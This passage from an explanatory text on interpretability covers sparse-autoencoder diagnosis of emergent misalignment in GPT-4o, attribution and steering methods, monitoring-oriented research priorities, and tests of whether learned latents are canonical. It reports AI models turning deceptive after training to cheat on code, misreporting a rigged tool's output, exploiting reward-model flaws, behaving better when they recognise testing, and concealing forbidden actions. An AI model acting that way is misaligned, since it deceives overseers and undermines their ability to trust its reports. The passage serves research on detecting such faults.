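Two further results suggested where to look. First, the fault appeared in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, when the team trained it by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers. Reinforcement learning supplies only a score for each answer, which contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen. Second, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes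 mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

### Comparing latents before and after

The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training. They ran the original chat model and the fine-tuned ones on the 44 prompts and calculated how much higher each latent's average activity was in the fine-tuned models. They then numbered the latents by their average increase over nine misaligned models, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

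A latent's activation can rise sharply without causing misalignment, so the team tested the top 1,000 latents by steering the original GPT-4o with each one. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten that raised misalignment most, and found that steering the misaligned models the opposite way along these directions made them less misaligned.

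Only one of those ten latents was among the thirty whose activity had risen most. The other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so an investigator who tested only the top thirty would have missed them.

The strongest latent was #10. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a wartime pilot joking about firing on a crowd. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

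In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering up along #10 made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Steering down almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective on the one trained on bad legal advice. The paper calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" because strengths high enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

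Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of those characters would write wrong advice, so fine-tuning can make the wrong answers more probable by strengthening such a character. This also strengthens the rest of the character's behaviour.

The toxic persona latent (#10) had the strongest effect of any latent the search found, but it doesn't account for the whole fault. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for satire did produce factual errors. No single latent produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

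The increase in the latent's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. When the team mixed good and bad training data, the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code, but the latent's activity rose noticeably at 5%. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the 44 prompts but had become more deceptive in other tests. That result is more impressive because the team hadn't used this kind of fault to choose the latent.

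### Repair by further training

The team repaired the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code. OpenAI reports that 30 steps of four examples each brought the misalignment score to zero. The paper reports 35 steps, with one ambiguous answer remaining. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after 35 steps, even though the fault had come from code.

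Both models looked repaired on the 44 prompts, but at the end of training, the one repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects, without undoing the insecure coding that started it. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels even after 180 steps.

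Anyone could have tried this repair without a sparse autoencoder, because training on good answers is an obvious response to training on bad ones. The autoencoder contributed an explanation and a possible warning signal. Wang and colleagues say it gave them hypotheses faster than simpler methods did. They also point out that the case was easy, because they already knew about the behaviour, a model could grade it, and they could compare the network before and after a short period of training. But when they repeated the first step on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100.

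### Latents that fell

The first search covered only latents whose activity had risen. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 whose activity had fallen most. Several of these tracked advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text. Steering the misaligned models to raise the activity of these latents made the models behave better.

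The latent whose activation fell most was also the best for repair. Steering toward it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. The other latents that reduced misalignment all made answers less coherent. OpenAI calls this latent the "assistant persona". It was most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages.

Many of these latents caused only limited misalignment when steered down in the original model, whereas steering the toxic persona latent could both cause misalignment and reduce it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona drives misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it. Redundancy could also explain the asymmetry. If a dozen latents all support the assistant's usual manner, lowering one may change little because the others remain. Steering several down together would help distinguish these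 explanations.

### Asking which latents contributed to an answer

Comparing activity before and after fine-tuning requires a second, well-behaved version of the model, and it ranks latents by how much they changed instead of by how they affected the answer. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems with the kind of first-order attribution described in the previous section.

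They start from a prompt that the faulty model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well. Let L be the model's loss on a bad answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many other prompts, and d the latent's decoder direction. If we replace the projection of a on d with that of ā, the loss rises by approximately

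δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

where g is the gradient of L with respect to a. A large positive δ means that the bad answer would become less likely without this latent's contribution. The latent has to be unusually active and also to affect the answer. A gradient alone would find latents that *could* produce the answer, including ones that were inactive at the time.

Suppose latent A is 4 units above its average and its g·d is −0.01, so its δ is 0.04. Latent B is only 0.5 units above its average, but its g·d is −0.6, so its δ is 0.3. B therefore ranks first by attribution, although A would rank first by activity.

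The next step is to compute each latent's δ for a good answer to the same prompt and subtract it from the δ for the bad answer. The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, because the model processes the prompt before writing either one, so only the gradients differ. If A's gradient is −0.01 again, its two values of δ cancel, as they should for a latent that makes any fluent answer more likely. If B's gradient is +0.2 for the good answer, its δ is −0.1 and the difference is 0.4. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

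For simplicity, the formula ignores the autoencoder's encoder and uses only the decoder direction. It therefore measures a direction's contribution whether or not the encoder would have activated the latent.

The first test used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The researchers steered with the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by change in activity. The attribution list contained more latents that could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second test, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Attribution has an advantage in this comparison because it uses information about which answers were bad.

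The same latent ranked first in both tests. It was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it "provocative". Steering with it also had the largest effect of any latent in both tests, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

They find it surprising that one latent is behind two such different faults. Perhaps both faults involve a tendency towards extreme statements, which the latent produces. But steering strongly towards inflammatory rhetoric would probably raise many measures of bad behaviour, so the steering results are weaker evidence of a common cause than the attribution scores. A good next test would be to remove the latent's contribution from the original bad answers and see whether the model still prefers them.

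### Removing gender from a classifier

Unlike the GPT-4o repair, the repair of the occupation classifier mentioned earlier depended on the diagnosis. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, which repairs a classifier by removing the latents that a person judges irrelevant to its task.

A linear classifier was trained on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could classify every example correctly by learning gender. On balanced data, it got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

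The researchers used attribution to find 67 latents that influenced the classifier, read the text that activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%, and the share of predictions that matched gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the latents still removed, and accuracy on profession rose to 93.1%, about the same as the 93.0% reached by a classifier trained on balanced data.

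So a person with no balanced data could repair the classifier about as well as someone who had it. But the task suited the method, because a person could easily recognise the unwanted latents and the repaired system only had to choose between two labels, so the intervention could not damage any generated text.

### An accurate reading and a failed repair

In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues reported the opposite result in a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave language models 400 descriptions of patients and asked what should happen next. Physicians had judged 144 of these cases hazardous, meaning they needed urgent action. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, flagged 65 of them, yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

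The researchers tried to use this internal information to correct the missed hazards. They tested three interventions on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through 33,732 named concepts. The table includes the random controls they ran at a comparable strength.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, turning off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
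| Steerling, turning off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, setting 20 hazard-related SAE latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, setting random SAE latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at low strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at low strength | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

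The best result came from steering along the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, but this still left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new patients.

The reported gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it does comes from subtracting Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. But these figures measure different things. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks urgent cases above routine ones, while a detection rate depends on the threshold for calling a case urgent.

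The scoring probably also counted many detections as misses, because it relied on a program that looked for keywords in Qwen's answers and could miss advice such as contacting the patient's doctor. A better program raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, or from 65 hazards to about 105. Basu and colleagues reply that the keyword program scored steered and unsteered answers in the same way. But a change of wording alone could still turn a miss into a "correction".

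The probe's score also has a weakness, because some of its accuracy may have come from writing style, which has no bearing on what a patient needs. Physicians invented half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The invented half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, so a probe that only told invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe did much better than that.

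The SAE result is the hardest to interpret. Basu and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on only 62,662 token activations, all from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 latents were active at once, which is not very sparse. They found 3,695 latents associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 altered no output. They suggest that later layers compensated. The intervention may also have been too weak, or a coding mistake may have kept it from reaching the model. Testing an intervention large enough that it should certainly change the text would have shown whether it was reaching the model.

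Even with these problems, the study is a fair warning to investigators, who could easily see a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 and assume the repair would be simple.

### Why reading and repairing come apart

One reason is that the fault may occur after the point the probe reads. In the cabinet sentence, a probe may correctly read "plural" before a later attention head gives more weight to "cabinet". Strengthening the plural signal might help even though that signal was already correct.

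The medical study contains some evidence of this. The direction that separated hazards from harmless cases had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones, so a weak hazard signal only partly distinguished the misses. The second direction was also a poor guide, with an AUROC of 0.814.

There's also no reason to expect Qwen's errors to share one cause, since the hazards in the invented cases fell into 18 categories, from drug interactions to breaches of privacy. A steering vector, however, adds the same change to every case. In the misaligned GPT-4o, by contrast, a short period of training on one kind of data had shifted behaviour in the same general direction on many prompts, so one push in the opposite direction could plausibly counter much of that shift.

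Finally, a direction may be easy to read but have little effect on later parts of the network. Anthropic reported in a May 2026 research note that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. The latent's activity alone doesn't contain this information.

Steering can still repair some faults. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a model's wrong answers on multiple-choice questions to its attention, then raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93% by steering a single latent. They had first located the step that went wrong, which a probe alone can't do because it shows only that the information is available.

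When a repair fails, the probe's reading may still be useful. Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

### From full decomposition to monitoring

The large interpretability teams have moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons for Google DeepMind's change of course. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations for a given sparsity, but in hindsight couldn't say how useful a smaller error was. They learned more from tests such as the one on harmful requests.

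The main example is again Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognises when it is being tested. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on the existing tests, but when the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know whether the vector was one of the model's own units.

In their post, Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with more time. One reader objected to their focus on practical results, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that it's nearly impossible to plan a breakthrough by asking in advance how it will be useful. Nanda and colleagues leave room for exploratory work, but want researchers to check it regularly against a concrete task.

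Anthropic has used a method that describes activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two language models are trained together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for a small reconstruction error, and the final reconstructions explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

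This helped with a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

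The researchers guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. This strongly supports the diagnosis, because the descriptions led to a prediction about the training data that could have been wrong. Retraining without the faulty examples would test the diagnosis directly.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. They may quote a sentence that isn't in the text, or name a king the text never mentions. Statements are more reliable when they describe the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check in other ways.

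They did this when Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation tool's output. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how latents affect one another and the answer, showed the same early calculation, and also showed that the model's attention put more weight on this earlier answer than on the tool's result. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers didn't conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

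In a more controlled test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents given the descriptions could find this root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, the model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained some knowledge of the hidden objective, an advantage the autoencoder lacked. When the descriptions came from a later layer, they mentioned individual flaws but not the root cause.

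Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had also changed its focus. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly works on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

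Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, so investigations need to be clear enough for people outside the company to follow.

### What to record

Others can check such an investigation only if they know how it was done. The cases above suggest what a record should contain:

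- The exact model, training data, prompts and settings for generating answers. Basu and colleagues sampled their baseline answers with some randomness but switched it off for two of the steering experiments. The unsteered answers in such a comparison need to come from the same setting as the steered ones.
- The scoring rule and the full text of the answers. Without the text, nobody could have rescored Qwen's answers with a better keyword program.
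- The number of candidates and the rule for narrowing them down. A latent that survives a search through 2.1 million needs stronger confirmation than one chosen in advance.
- The direction itself, the layer and tokens where it was applied, the strength relative to the usual length of an activation, and any replacement value used for ablation.
- A random control at the strength that gave the best result. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for theirs, although at half that strength their direction did clearly better than a random one.
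- Corrected errors and newly broken answers, counted separately on cases that played no part in finding the direction.
- A prediction that could have failed, such as the existence of the mistranslated training examples, and any predictions that did fail.

Outsiders couldn't repeat the measurements from the GPT-4o investigation even with a perfect record, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's weights. Turner and colleagues have produced the same fault in open models, some with only half a billion parameters. Another team could train autoencoders on those models and check whether a toxic persona appears again.

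## Checking whether learned latents are the network's own units

The toxic persona latent came from a single sparse autoencoder. Steering with it changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and that result would hold even if a second autoencoder, trained on the same activations, had no such latent. But it would then be harder to argue that a toxic persona is one of the units GPT-4o computes with.

A network's true basis would have to be unique and complete, its units would have to be indivisible, and the network would have to use them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units *canonical* if it meets the first three conditions. Several groups have tested SAEs against these conditions, usually by retraining them with one thing changed. Older mathematics gives some idea of when an SAE could succeed.

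### When the data determine the dictionary

Even if we know the dictionary, we can't always tell which of its directions make up a given activation. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1). The first and third add up to (0, 0, 2), and so do the second and fourth. The activation (0, 0, 2) therefore has two equally sparse codes.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with nonzero weights, equals zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the standard theorem that if an activation has a code with fewer than spark/2 active directions, every other code for that activation has more. The spark in this example is four, so the theorem covers codes with one active direction but not codes with two.

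The theorem assumes that a code reproduces the activation exactly, but SAEs leave an error. Random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, almost always have a spark of 769, which is high enough for the theorem to guarantee that exact codes with up to 384 active directions are unique. Learned dictionaries, however, often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. A dictionary with an exactly opposite pair has a spark of 2, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. An investigator can't simply measure the spark of a large SAE, because the calculation is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes.

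An SAE also has to learn the dictionary from the data. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that the data determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if the spark is large enough and the data contain enough examples of every combination of k directions. One version of the proof uses k times as many examples of each combination as there are combinations. For pairs out of ten directions, that means 90 examples of each of the 45 pairs, or 4,050 in all. For 64 directions out of 16,384, no dataset could contain even one example of each combination. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extended the result to noisy data and to data that contain only some of the combinations.

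Nelson and colleagues adapted these conditions to SAEs. Two SAEs with low enough error will have nearly the same directions and codes if the directions that occur together are close to orthogonal and their strengths vary enough. For every direction, two randomly chosen activations must also sometimes share that direction and no other, so no two directions may always occur together.

This last condition matters because without it, an SAE can learn the wrong latents. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always occur together, each with a strength between 1 and 2. An SAE with latents along (2, 1) and (1, 2) can also reconstruct all of these activations, and with a lower L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' values. For the activation (2, 1), the values along the true directions sum to 2 + 1 = 3, while a single latent of length one along (2, 1) reconstructs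 it with a value of √5, or about 2.24. If the first feature sometimes occurred alone, the wrong latents couldn't reconstruct it, because no non-negative mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (1, 0).

Features that often occur together can be hard to recover, even if they sometimes occur apart. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one training method recovers all the features in a certain kind of data, but finds that the method fails beyond a critical level of co-occurrence.

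### Absorption and splitting

Many concepts imply a broader one, as "labrador" implies "dog", but the broader one can occur without them. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors for the broad and narrow concepts, and suppose that c never occurs without p. An SAE with one latent for each vector reconstructs p + c by setting both latents to 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2.

If we replace the c latent with one along p + c, the new latent reconstructs p + c by itself, with a value of √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41. Activations that contain only p still use the p latent, with a penalty of 1. The SAE reconstructs everything as well as before and has a smaller penalty. A TopK limit also favors the merged latent, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

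After the swap, the p latent is inactive whenever c is present. Researchers call this *absorption*. In one known case, a latent for words that start with S was inactive on "short", which had its own latent. In the cabinet sentence, a latent for "keys" could absorb "plural subject" in the same way. An investigator who checked only the plural latent would see zero and wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the plural. Projecting the activation onto p would avoid this mistake, because the projection of p + c on p is still 1.

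*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger SAE has several narrow latents in place of a smaller SAE's single broad one. In an early example from Anthropic, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII characters.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting and absorption both follow from the training objective. In an optimal dictionary under the L1 penalty, no latent can be active only while another is active, unless the two point the same way. Splitting and absorption satisfy this constraint by replacing the hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories, such as "labrador" and "any other dog". So if an SAE has no pair of latents for "dog" and "labrador", that is very little evidence about whether the network represents labradors as a kind of dog.

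Dorrell looked for exceptions to the rule in an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 14 million pairs of latents, none broke the rule on the kind of text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active every time a latent for words like "as" was. An investigator can therefore also treat exceptions as a warning that an SAE no longer suits the text.

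Splitting also doesn't stop at a natural level of detail. Latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the activation (3, 4) with an L1 penalty of 7, whereas one latent along (0.6, 0.8) does it with a penalty of 5. If the number of latents is unlimited, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has a separate latent for every direction in which the data lie. Splitting therefore ends only when the latents run out, so the point where it stops doesn't show that they form a true basis. Dorrell's analysis covers an idealised form of L1 training, without the limits that a real encoder adds, so it explains why latents tend to split better than it predicts how far a particular SAE will go.

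### Retraining with another seed

The most direct test of uniqueness is to train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the *seed*, the number that determines its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

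Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

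Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. So each run misses interpretable latents that another run finds, which is evidence against completeness as well as uniqueness.

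*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that this and similar studies used smaller SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty. In their own tests, L1 training also gave more overlap between seeds than TopK. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

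Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. This rate is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the encoder weights didn't have to match. The table compares several designs with about 60 active latents. Latents count as "stable" if they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" if they reappeared in at most 5%.

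| SAE design | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of k at once | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the stable latents worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of them responded to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

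This is the best reply to the seed results so far. Someone who steers with a latent that reappears in nearly every run isn't relying on an accident of initialisation. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out errors that the training objective causes every time. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty under any seed, and the L1 design is the most consistent in the table. A dictionary could be perfectly reproducible and still merge "plural subject" with "keys" in every run.

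Gerasimov and colleagues also asked what the unstable latents have in common. They built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run recovered the plane but divided it up differently. On GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run also spanned much the same subspace as those from another. By one measure, however, this subspace had about 60% as many dimensions as the whole residual stream, so comparing it to a plane is a little generous. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

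### Attempts to restore stability

One remedy is to combine training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the combined SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and most of its latents were stable. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* instead gives the latents a fixed order during training, so the first few must reconstruct the activation as well as they can before later ones add detail.

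Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to suit their theorem. They let latents take negative values, so that one latent can replace two opposite ones. They added a penalty that pushes the directions of latents that are active together towards right angles, and they gave the encoder several steps to choose its latents. They then measured how much two runs agreed on which latents were active for a given input, because they had proved that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still use it differently. The measure is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

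On synthetic data with 4,096 known directions, agreement rose from 11% for an ordinary TopK SAE to 99.7% with all three changes. On activations from Pythia-160M, an ordinary SAE had 40% agreement, and allowing negative values raised it to 63%. Adding the penalty lowered it to 53%, and adding the multi-step encoder lowered it further to 38%, although that version had the smallest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. Real activations may also violate the theorem's assumptions, which the synthetic data satisfied by design.

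A latent can also be unstable under rewording, especially if it barely makes the top k. Huang and colleagues found that the latents closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94% of rewordings, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. They added a training term so that latents active on a sentence would still rank above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. This raised the reliability of rare latents by almost nine percentage points with little loss of reconstruction quality. The added reliability is useful for debugging, but it doesn't show that a latent is a feature.

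### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They wanted to know whether the extra latents in a larger SAE contain new information or only describe the information in smaller SAEs more finely.

Leask and colleagues' method, *SAE stitching*, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already has a latent with a value of 5 along some direction, adding a copy makes the total 10 and the error grows. If it has no latent for that direction, adding one shrinks the error. They found that the highest cosine similarity between a new latent and any existing one predicts fairly well whether the error will grow or shrink. They called a latent *novel* if this similarity was below 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. Novel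 latents can be added directly, while reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. So the smaller SAE's list of latents was incomplete.

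Stitching can't show directly that the largest SAE is incomplete, because there is no larger one to compare it with. But the error was still falling at the end of the series, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and no size stood out as the one at which the set of latents was complete.

Some reconstruction latents resembled *several* latents in the smaller SAE, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate what may be happening with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. If the directions are orthogonal and of length one, the L1 penalty again falls from 2 to 1.41. With enough latents available, merging colour and shape therefore lowers the penalty even though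 they vary independently.

To look for such mixtures, the team trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test the labels, the team gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. The language model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

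The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the large SAE's directions can be described roughly as sums of the small SAE's. This is evidence that the large SAE's latents are divisible, but it isn't conclusive. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained part of the "Einstein" direction might be specific to Einstein. A network could also have a real unit for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those of related concepts. Like the large SAE, the meta-SAE has a sparsity limit, so its own latents may be mixtures. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

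### Training on a randomised network

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this fact to test the scores researchers use to judge SAEs. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

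A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the label whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored worse. This fits Anthropic's 2023 finding of a clear difference between trained and randomised versions of a one-layer transformer.

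A random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds to that word. "Active on the word *nature*" is an excellent label for such a latent because it is easy to check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, while latents in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few tokens. The average label score did not reflect this difference.

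The result undermines a common argument for the fourth condition, that the network uses the latents in its computation. The argument relies on latents having good labels, but a good label shows only that a latent responds to something people can describe. One could reply that the SAE described the random network correctly, since such a network does little more than pass on a word's identity. Heap and colleagues accept this as a possible reading.

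Retraining an SAE with another seed distinguishes a trained network from a randomly initialised one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high label scores. An investigator who can train only one more SAE would therefore do better to train it on the real network with a different seed than to collect more labels.

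### Replacing learned directions with random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. In their synthetic test, three of four SAE designs missed over 90% of the known features despite reconstructing the activations fairly well. The fourth design, TopK, reconstructed them equally well and recovered 43% of the features. The features that the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most common.

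The spark theorem suggests that the data didn't prevent training from finding the right dictionary. The synthetic features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so their spark was almost certainly 101, which makes codes with up to 50 active features unique. On average, only 20 were active. The right dictionary could therefore be found, at least with exact reconstruction and enough data, but training stopped at a different one. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. This comparison doesn't settle which design to use, because TopK was also the least consistent design in the table of seed results.

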